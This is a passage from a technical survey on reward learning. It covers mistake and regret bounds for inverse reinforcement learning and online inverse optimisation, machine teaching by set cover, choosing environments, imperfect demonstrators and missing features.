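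The number of demonstrations stays low because each one grows with k, supplying k bits of information, just as an expert does by setting k switches in environment C. A single trajectory would show the human's choice in only one of the k states, so a learner that sees one trajectory per task needs at least on the order of k log(1/ε) trajectories.

A learner may also be able to choose the task rewards but not the environment. If it sets R = −c, all policies look equally good to it, while the human optimises w* − c. Any policy more than ε below the best is a possible mistake. Once no such policies are left, all policies have returns within ε of each other under w* − c. This guarantees that w* − c is small only if the policies' feature expectations vary enough in every direction.

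To measure that variation, Amin and colleagues define a diversity score, which they call the spread. We write the feature expectations of K policies as the columns of a matrix, subtract the average column from each, and take the kth largest singular value. If the score is positive, some sequence of O(k² log(k/ε)) task rewards brings every weight to within

ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread

of the truth, provided that the learner breaks ties in a way that exposes its remaining mistakes. If the matrix includes every deterministic policy, the score is zero exactly when the environment has a free direction.

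The factor √K can grow exponentially in k, because the number of policies can, but the spread can grow just as fast. In environment C, with all 2^k switch settings as columns and the features scaled as above, the spread is √(2^k)/(2k), so the error is at most about 1.4kε. The bound is much larger in the coin game, about 220ε, even though the game has only two features, because its six policies differ very little in how they trade off the coin against the wall.

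### Weights that depend on context

So far the same weights have applied to every task. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, let them depend on a context, such as the age and weight of a patient with sepsis. The context c is a list of m non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the weights in that context are cᵀW, where W is an unknown matrix with m rows and k columns. The return of a policy with feature expectations μ is then

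cᵀWμ = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ μⱼ Wᵢⱼ.

This is linear in the mk entries of W, so we can treat the problem as an ordinary one whose mk features are the products cᵢμⱼ. The bound for the ellipsoid method becomes O(m²k² log(mk/ε)) mistakes if we hold the discount factor constant. Describing patients by five numbers therefore multiplies the bound by at least 25.

Demonstrations in a single context constrain only one mixture of the rows of W, so at least (m − 1)k directions stay free however many demonstrations we observe. We need at least m different contexts to constrain every direction. The advantage of learning W is that the learner can apply it to patients whose context it has never seen.

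### Tasks drawn at random

Assuming that an adversary picks the worst possible tasks is pessimistic. Suppose instead that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that the learner has seen the expert's choice in N of them.

Let δ be the features of an expert's choice minus those of an option the expert rejected. Reward weights w are consistent with the expert's choices if w · δ ≥ 0 for every δ. The maximum-margin estimate is the shortest w for which w · δ is at least the length of δ for every δ. Its direction is as far as possible from the nearest boundary where the expert's choice would tie with a rejected option.

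The optimality conditions imply that this w is a sum of non-negative multiples of differences whose constraints hold with equality. In k dimensions, at most k of these differences are enough to form w. They come from at most k demonstrations, which would produce the same estimate by themselves, so dropping any other demonstration leaves the estimate unchanged.

Now imagine computing the estimate from N + 1 demonstrations. At most k of them matter, and each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have come last. The chance that the last one matters is therefore at most k/(N + 1). If it doesn't matter, the first N demonstrations already gave the same estimate. This proves that

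P(the next demonstration changes the estimate) ≤ k/(N + 1).

If the estimate predicts the wrong choice, the demonstration must change the estimate, so the bound on the chance of a change also applies to the chance of a wrong prediction. To get this chance below 1%, 999 demonstrations are enough for 10 features and 9,999 for 100.

The argument assumes that the expert's weights are fixed, that its choice is always the unique best one, and that the features capture the reward exactly. The next task must come from the same distribution as the others. Some w must also satisfy all the constraints, which is guaranteed if every task has finitely many options. The value k/(N + 1) is an average over all the demonstrations the learner might have seen, so an unlucky learner could do worse.

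Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* that the chance of a learner's error rate on new tasks exceeding ε is at most the chance of getting fewer than k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Integrating this bound over ε gives k/(N + 1) again. With 10 features and 1,000 demonstrations, the error rate is at most 2.6% with 95% probability. They also prove that, in the worst case, no learner can improve on the rate k/N by more than a constant factor.

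If the learner updates its estimate after every task, we can add up these chances. Over T tasks, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most k(1 + log(T/k)), or about 79 for 10 features and 10,000 tasks.

### Adding up the losses

Research on online inverse linear optimisation adds up the losses from wrong predictions rather than counting them, so a trivial error matters less than a disastrous one. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a set of options and recommends one, x̂. It then sees the expert's choice, x, which is the best option under the weight vector w*. The regret is the sum of w* · (x − x̂) over all rounds. An option can be a whole policy, described by its feature expectations. An adversary chooses the options, and w* and every option have length at most one.

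Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, trace the problem to Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, who posed it in 2017 and obtained a regret of order √T. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel reduced this to k⁴ log T, and Gollapudi and colleagues reduced it further to k log T by planning for a centre of mass. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, matched the k log T bound with a method whose computation per round does not grow with T.

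Gollapudi and colleagues also proved a bound that does not depend on T, but it grows faster than exponentially with k. The first bounds independent of T and polynomial in k for arbitrary sets of options appeared in 2026. In August, Dewasurendra proved a bound of order k using a rule that takes exponential time in k. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, achieved the same order with about k² operations per round. Later in September, Sakaue (2026) proved a bound of order √k in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, and in October Gupta and colleagues made the method deterministic and fast.

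| Regret, up to a constant | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|
| √T | Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 | Gradient descent |
| k⁴ log T | Besbes and colleagues, 2021 | Centre of the smallest enclosing region |
| k log T | Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021; Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | Centre of mass; Newton-type updates |
| k | Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | Deterministic, about k² operations per round |
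| √k | Sakaue, September 2026 | Randomised, no polynomial bound on running time |
| √k | Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | Deterministic, polynomial time |

No learner can guarantee expected regret below √k. Suppose every weight is 1/√k or −1/√k, with signs chosen at random, and the options in round j are plus or minus one unit of feature j. Earlier rounds give no information about the sign of w_j, so the learner chooses wrongly half the time and loses 2/√k each time it does. After k rounds, its expected regret is k × ½ × 2/√k = √k.

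The constants differ enormously. For 100 features, the lower bound is 10. The guarantee is about 128 for the October method, about 2,100 for Cai and colleagues, and about 21 million for Sakaue's September method.

### How the October algorithm works

The algorithms of Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues keep an estimate p of the weights and a matrix H that records how much they have learned in each direction. The learner recommends the best option under p. If the expert chooses differently, let v be the expert's option minus the learner's, scaled to length one. The argument used for the ellipsoid shows that r = (w* − p) · v is not negative. The loss in that round is at most 2r. The learner moves p by αH⁻¹v, where α is a small constant, and then adds a multiple of vvᵀ to H. Its steps are therefore shorter in directions it has explored more.

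Each step also adds a term of about α²s² to the bound, where s² = vᵀH⁻¹v. The older bounds grew with log T because the sum of these terms kept growing. With one feature, H is a number. If it grows by a fixed amount each round, s² falls like 1/t, and its sum over T rounds grows like log T. Cai and colleagues divide each addition to H by s. This makes H grow like t², so s² falls like 1/t², which has a finite sum.

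The proof tracks the squared distance from p to w*, measured using H, and adding γvvᵀ to H increases this distance by about γr². Cai and colleagues never reverse these increases, so they have to keep their additions small, which makes their regret bound larger than necessary by a factor of order √k.

The new idea in Gupta and colleagues is to delete an addition once p has moved a set distance Δ along v from where the learner made it. At that point, p is only r − Δ short of w* in that direction. Deleting the term reduces the squared distance by γ(r − Δ)², so the net increase is

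γr² − γ(r − Δ)² = 2γΔr − γΔ².

The r² terms cancel, though the formula is slightly more complicated because p moves a little during the round in which the learner makes the addition. The original step reduced the squared distance by about 2αr, and the algorithm sets γ and Δ so that 2γΔr is only αr. That leaves a reduction of αr, while the term −γΔ² offsets what the step adds to the squared distance.

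Only the additions that the learner never deletes still have to be accounted for. Their values of s² sum to at most 9k, because each addition lowers the trace of a matrix, and that trace starts at k and cannot become negative. The sum of r over all rounds is then at most 1/α + (81/8)kα. With α = 1/(3√k), this is less than 6.4√k, and doubling it bounds the regret by 13√k.

The learner can use its own movements to decide when to delete a term, without knowing r or w*. Without these deletions, if v were the same in every round, the learner's steps would shrink so quickly that p could never move further than 3/√k in total. With ten or more features, p might then never reach w*, and the regret would grow in proportion to T. A system of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 4 found the proof, and Gupta and colleagues verified it with the Lean proof checker.

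### Putting the rates in the same units

Sakaue and colleagues prove that regret of order k is unavoidable, where k is the number of features, using a hard case in which the options' length grows in proportion to √k. If we rescale the options to length one, the lower bound becomes √k, which is consistent with the √k regret that later methods achieve.

The regret also depends on the shape of the set of possible weights. In November, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) extended the October method to other sets of weights. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the regret is only of order log k. Syed and Schapire's bound for feature matching replaced k with log k under the same assumption.

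The November paper also covers imperfect experts. If the weights have length at most one and the expert's choices fall short of the optimum by D in total, the learner's regret relative to those choices is of order √k + k^(1/4)√D.

A total regret of Reg allows at most Reg/ε mistakes, meaning rounds with a loss above ε. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, each weight can be as large as one, so w* can have length √k, which raises the October guarantee from 13√k to 13k. The known task rewards cancel as before, so the learner makes at most 13k/ε mistakes. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 13,000, compared with 121,000 for the ellipsoid method and about 800 for the centre of mass. As ε shrinks, the regret-based bound grows as 1/ε, much faster than the log(1/ε) growth of the other two, so it is a poor guide to the number of small mistakes.

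Conversely, regret can be smaller than k log(1/ε) even when the learner makes that many mistakes. In the hard case of Amin and colleagues, the range of each weight halves with each pass the adversary makes through the features, and so do the losses. The expected loss is about k/4 on the first pass, k/8 on the second and so on, for a total of k/2.

A learner with bounded regret can make infinitely many mistakes if the losses shrink fast enough. Sakaue notes that the September result does not guarantee finitely many suboptimal recommendations. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) bounds both the number of mistakes and the regret independently of T when the options are integer vectors. If these integers are bounded and the best option is always unique, only finitely many differences between options are possible, so a nonzero loss cannot be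 arbitrarily small.

Bounds against an adversary also apply to random tasks. Fatemi and colleagues give a distribution of tasks for which certain estimators have an expected regret of at least k log((T + 1)/(k + 1)), and conclude that random tasks are effectively as hard as adversarial ones for these estimators. Each estimator chooses the consistent weights that maximise or minimise some fixed linear function, so its estimate is at a corner of the consistent set. The October method's regret stays bounded on the same tasks, so the logarithmic growth is due to the choice of estimator.

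### Low regret without the true weights

None of these regret bounds implies that the learner finds w*. If no task offers a choice that depends on feature 3, even a completely wrong estimate of w₃ adds no regret.

Low regret can be a sign that the tasks tested very little. Cai and colleagues prove that if the options all lie in the same flat space of dimension q, a version of their method has regret of at most 84q, regardless of the number of features. With 1,000 features and q = 1, the learner's regret is at most 84, even though 999 directions of weight space remain untested.

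The October method's guarantee on the estimate p itself is very weak. Gupta and colleagues prove that p always stays within about 1.46 of w*. But p starts at zero, at most 1 from w*, so the guarantee allows p to end up further away than it began.

A bound on total regret also doesn't limit when the losses occur. A robot could cross a million grids of dirt and grass without error and then drive into lava on the next one. The bound includes that loss, and the robot learns from the human's correction only afterwards.

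Amin and colleagues do, however, prove that if no possible task could make the learner lose more than ε, then each of its estimated weights is within ε of the true one. But the learner usually cannot confirm that this condition holds unless it can choose the tasks.

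## Choosing demonstrations and environments that narrow the set

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward weights chooses the demonstrations that rule out the most alternatives. This provides a benchmark for learners who choose their own questions, since they can rarely do better than a teacher who knows the answer.

### Teaching by set cover

Brown and Niekum treat choosing demonstrations as a set cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The items are the half-spaces that the expert's policy implies, and each possible demonstration is a set containing the half-spaces it reveals.

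The algorithm computes the optimal policy for the known weights and writes one inequality, a · w ≥ 0, for each action the expert does not take. It then drops the redundant inequalities. To test one, it minimises a · w by linear programming, subject to the others. If the minimum is not negative, the others imply this inequality. Finally, it repeatedly adds the demonstration that reveals the most remaining inequalities, until the demonstrations cover them all.

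In the earlier grid of six white and grey cells, only two inequalities remain when γ = 0.9. White's weight must be at most zero, and grey's must be at most 2.539 times white's. One demonstration from the top right corner to the exit implies both, so it conveys as much as the whole policy. Brown and Niekum also show a demonstration from another cell that does not rule out the two colours being equally bad.

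This greedy rule doesn't always find the smallest collection. Brown and Niekum call it a (1 − 1/e)-approximation, but that guarantee is for covering as many half-spaces as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. For covering all of them, the standard guarantee is that the rule uses at most 1 + ln m times the minimum number of demonstrations, where m is the most half-spaces that any one demonstration reveals.

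The algorithm was tested on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state and the expert's action there. The comparison included Cakmak and Lopes's volume-sampling algorithm.

| Method | State-action pairs shown | Wrong actions by the learner | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 |
| Set cover, keeping redundant half-spaces | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 |
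| Volume estimate, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |

Each pair the greedy rule adds covers at least one new half-space, so the policies implied at least 17 non-redundant half-spaces on average, more than twice the number of features.

Brown and Niekum also varied the number of features on 6×6 grids. The set-cover algorithm chose more demonstrations as the number of features grew. The number chosen by the volume method levelled off, and with ten or more features it was consistently too low. The experts were deterministic, so tied actions could not have reduced the volume to zero. A likelier cause is that the method used a million random samples, and usually none of them will land in a cone that is small enough. In environment C with 30 switches, for example, the cone's share is about one in a billion.

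Set cover served as a benchmark for three strategies a learner can use to choose which state to ask about, tested on 100 grids with ten features. All three did about equally well at first, but asking about the state where the expert's action was most uncertain ended up no better than asking at random. Asking about the state where the learner's current best guess risked the largest loss came closest to the benchmark.

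A learner can narrow the set further if it knows that a teacher chose the demonstrations. In one example, a teacher shows a single trajectory along a row of orange, white and black cells. Several rankings of the colours fit the trajectory, but the learner favours rewards for which it would have been an informative choice. It concludes that orange and black are equally good and better than white. This inference assumes that the trajectory was chosen to teach, so a demonstrator who chose the starting cell at random would mislead the learner.

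### How many half-spaces are enough

A cone is pointed if it contains no complete line. With fewer than k half-spaces, some direction is parallel to all the boundaries, so the cone contains a complete line in that direction. With k half-spaces the cone can be pointed, as when w_j ≥ 0 for every feature.

A teacher who can choose any half-spaces needs k + 1 of them to leave a single ray, if there are at least two features. For example, suppose the ray is the one on which all the weights are equal and positive. The k inequalities w₁ ≥ w₂, w₂ ≥ w₃, …, w_k ≥ w₁ form a loop, so all the weights must be equal, and w₁ ≥ 0 then excludes the negative ones. Fewer half-spaces cannot work, because weights can move sideways from the ray in k − 1 dimensions. Blocking all of that movement takes at least k half-spaces, just as it takes three to trap a point in a plane. The boundaries of these half-spaces also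 contain the ray's reverse, so one more is needed to exclude it.

The loop requires an expert who is indifferent between the options in each comparison. If the expert strictly prefers one option each time, nearby weights in every direction also fit the behaviour, but k half-spaces can still narrow the consistent set to as thin a cone as we like. With ten features, suppose w₁ ≥ 0.999w₂, w₂ ≥ 0.999w₃ and so on, back to w₁₀ ≥ 0.999w₁. Apart from w = 0, all the weights must then be positive and within about 1% of each other. The environment has to offer choices this close, such as one unit of feature 1 or 0.999 units of feature 2.

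These are counts of half-spaces, and one demonstration can reveal many. One setting of the switches in environment C reveals k half-spaces, while one choice of route in environment B reveals k − 1, which is too few for a pointed cone.

With two features, a solid wedge has at most two sides, so two state-action pairs are enough to teach it. With three or more features, there is no limit on how many half-spaces a teacher may have to convey. With three, for example, the cone's cross-section can be a polygon with any number of sides. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies a learner that imitates the expert's actions directly, and proves that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In a small example from the paper, demonstrations in six, three or two states can all teach the same policy.

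### Choosing environments

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues extend set-cover teaching to several environments and other kinds of feedback.

Their main theorem concerns two environments with the same features and true weights. Suppose two trajectories in the second environment differ in feature totals by a vector outside the span of all such differences in the first. Then some wrong weight vector is consistent with all possible feedback from the first environment but not with feedback from the second.

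The proof subtracts from that difference the part that lies within the first environment's span. This leaves a direction u that affects no comparison in that environment. As with free directions, adding a large enough multiple of u to the true weights, with the right sign, reverses a comparison in the second environment.

The span here includes differences between individual trajectories, so it can be larger than the span of differences between policies. A person's preference for a dry delivery over an otherwise identical one in the rain reveals the weight on rain, which the delivery robot's own behaviour cannot reveal.

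The 200 layouts mentioned earlier were 2×3 grids with only two features, grey and white. Larian and colleagues sampled 40 layouts for each number of grey cells from one to five, and used all the optimal demonstrations in each. Layouts with more grey cells typically left larger regions. They treat this variation as confirming their theorem, but the theorem cannot explain all of it. Where a thin wedge remains, the feature differences already span the plane, so there is no direction u, and the remaining ambiguity is the ordinary kind that comes from inequalities. Because every grid has two features, the experiment also cannot show how ambiguity grows with k.

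On one of these small grids, Larian and colleagues compared demonstrations with choices between two trajectories, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations left the smallest region for every budget from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, because each one compares the expert's action with all the alternatives in every state it visits. Choices between trajectories came close with 15 or more pieces of feedback. With unlimited feedback, these choices leave the smallest region, because they can also rank two bad trajectories.

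The teaching algorithm lists every distinct half-space that feedback in any training environment could reveal. It greedily selects environments that together can reveal the whole list, and then greedily selects feedback within those environments.

Larian and colleagues tested the method on 6×6 grids and on grids with lava. The lava grids had four features: distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava, and a penalty per step. Each test used 50 environments with the same true weights and held out ten. The baseline distributed the same number of queries uniformly at random. The table gives the average number of environments each method used.

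| Feedback | 6×6 grids, selected | 6×6 grids, random | Lava grids, selected | Lava grids, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Choices between trajectories | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

In the held-out environments, the learner's average loss of return was zero on the 6×6 grids and near zero on the lava grids. Random teaching did worse on both, despite using more environments. Emergency stops were the weakest form of feedback for the selected environments. In one set of 50 lava grids, the average loss was 0.188 with emergency stops and zero with each of the other three kinds of feedback.

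The selected feedback also covered every half-space on the list, but only because the algorithm doesn't stop until they are all covered. The list leaves out duplicates but keeps half-spaces that others imply. Brown and Niekum needed almost four times as many demonstrations when they kept implied half-spaces, so removing them might reduce the number of environments too.

### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

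The demonstrators can also be imperfect, if we know a limit on how imperfect they are. Kim and colleagues assume a declared bound ε on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the optimum. They keep the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its bound.

Imperfect demonstrators with a declared bound on their loss can reveal more than a perfect one. Suppose all k true weights in environment C are 1, and we fix the scale by requiring the weights to sum to k. An expert who turns on every switch is consistent with any positive weights. Now suppose k demonstrators each leave a different switch off and lose exactly 1. If we declare a bound of 1 for each, no weight can be above 1, and since the weights sum to k, they must all equal 1.

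Which weights are consistent with the observed behaviour depends heavily on the upper bound we declare for each weight. If the bound is 0.9, no weights are consistent. If it is 1.2, each weight must be between 0.8 and 1.2 when there are two switches, but one weight could be zero when there are six.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. It shrinks the set exactly when its bound is below the largest loss it would suffer under some reward that is still consistent. This condition is hard to check by hand, so Kim and colleagues also give a simpler one that is sufficient but not necessary. Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α the fraction of its discounted time that the new one spends elsewhere. The set shrinks if

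ε < α/Z.

The proof uses a reward of 1/Z on every visited pair and zero elsewhere. Earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α/Z, so a bound below α/Z excludes this reward. If Z = 100 and α = 0.2, the bound must be below 0.002, which is 20% of the best possible return under this reward (0.01). The simpler condition assumes a separate weight for every state-action pair. With fewer features, this reward may not be available, in which case we have to return to the exact condition.

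Kim and colleagues also bound the largest loss that the true expert would suffer under any reward left in the set. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the expert and has a small average ε. The other doesn't need anyone to be close to the expert. Write d* for the expert's occupancy measure and d for a demonstrator's. Suppose a wrong reward r would make the expert lose more than δ. The bound requires a correct reward r′ and a demonstrator for which

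- the demonstrator's loss under r′ is within δ of its declared bound, and
- moving from r′ to r increases the expert's lead over the demonstrator, so that (r − r′) · (d* − d) > 0.

Suppose the demonstrator's loss is known to be at most ε. Consider a reward r under which the expert's loss is more than δ and the expert outperforms the demonstrator by more than ε − δ. The demonstrator's loss under r is the sum of these two amounts, so it exceeds ε and r is ruled out. If the expert outperforms the demonstrator by more than ε − δ under every reward for which the expert's loss is more than δ, then the expert loses at most δ under any remaining reward.

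The test used 20×20 grids with 20 portals as shortcuts, and every demonstrator had a bound of 0.1. When each demonstrator knew about a single portal, the true expert's loss under the chosen reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy baseline's loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the loss fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while the baseline's fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

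A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool. The trained model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The baseline averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These results also reflect the method's choice of the reward in the set that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be poor. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the bounds when they are unknown, but a bound that is too small can exclude the true reward.

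### When the learner sees fewer features

The methods so far assume that teacher and learner use the same features. Haug and colleagues study a learner that sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix with k columns. In the simplest case, A selects some of the k features. They define the teaching risk ρ as the length of the true weight vector's projection onto the directions that A maps to zero. If the true weight vector has length one, ρ ranges from 0 to 1.

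Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within η, as it sees them. If it sees some of the features unchanged, its return is within

η + ρD

of the teacher's, where D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. More demonstrations can reduce η but have no effect on ρ.

The corridor learner that sees only the middle cell can match the expert while heading the wrong way. Its risk is 1, the maximum, because that cell's weight is zero. A teacher can still raise the learner's worst-case return by demonstrating a worse policy. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the teacher's own return falls from 6.63 to 2.37, but the lowest return the learner can get while matching the demonstration rises from −6.63 to −2.37.

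The risk can fall slowly as the learner gains features. If all the true weights are the same size and the learner sees l of the k features, the risk is ρ = √(1 − l/k). With 100 features, the learner has to see 75 to halve the risk and 99 to reduce it to 0.1. If only six weights are nonzero, seeing those six features reduces the risk to zero.

Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher add features, each time choosing the one that reduces ρ most. They tested this on 20×20 grids with 100 true features and 70 random features available to teach. The learner did much better than when features were added at random. It did nearly as well as when the teacher simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature, which took far longer.

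They also prove that when ρ is positive, the expert's policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite environment the set is a polytope with corners, so the result can't be relied on to detect missing features. For example, if an expert in C turns on both of two switches and the learner sees only the first, a positive weight on that switch explains the behaviour perfectly.

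### When nobody can write down the weights

Set-cover teaching needs a teacher who knows the weights, as a robot does when it explains its own behaviour to people. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots behave, using demonstrations selected to target likely misconceptions about the weights. Asking participants to explain their answers or correct a wrong trajectory had no significant effect on their test scores. Participants did worse on the robot whose features involved closer trade-offs, so the half-spaces that narrow the cone most may also be the hardest for people to learn.

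A person teaching a robot is in a different position. If they could write down the weights, they could simply give them to the robot. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, by Shi and Knox, instead asks the person to choose between pairs of hypothetical trajectories. Each answer gives a half-space, and the method chooses each pair so that the boundary passes through a central point of the region that remains. The number of queries is of order

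k log(kR/ε),

where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the tolerance.

Methods of this kind guarantee that the remaining region is too small to contain a ball of radius ε, but it could still be long and thin. If we can ask about any trade-off, we can avoid this by testing each weight separately. Suppose the weights are non-negative and we want each one as a fraction of the largest, to within 0.01. Finding the largest takes k − 1 comparisons between single units of two features. We then compare a unit of each other feature with fractions of a unit of the feature with the largest weight. Each comparison halves the range of possible values, so seven reduce its width from 1 to 1/128. The total is 72 queries for 10 features and 792 for 100. A teacher who knew the ten weights could convey them about as precisely with ten half-spaces.

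Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never conflict, because the method skips questions whose answers it can already infer. This also means it can't detect a mistake, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights. They report no experiments. A person may also struggle to compare two trajectories that differ in dozens of features.

Hypothetical questions remove the need for an environment that varies every feature. If none of the training grids had contained lava, the environment-selection algorithm could have covered every half-space on its list and still left the weight on lava unconstrained. Shi and Knox's method could use questions about lava without building a grid that contained it, but only if the designer had included lava among the features.
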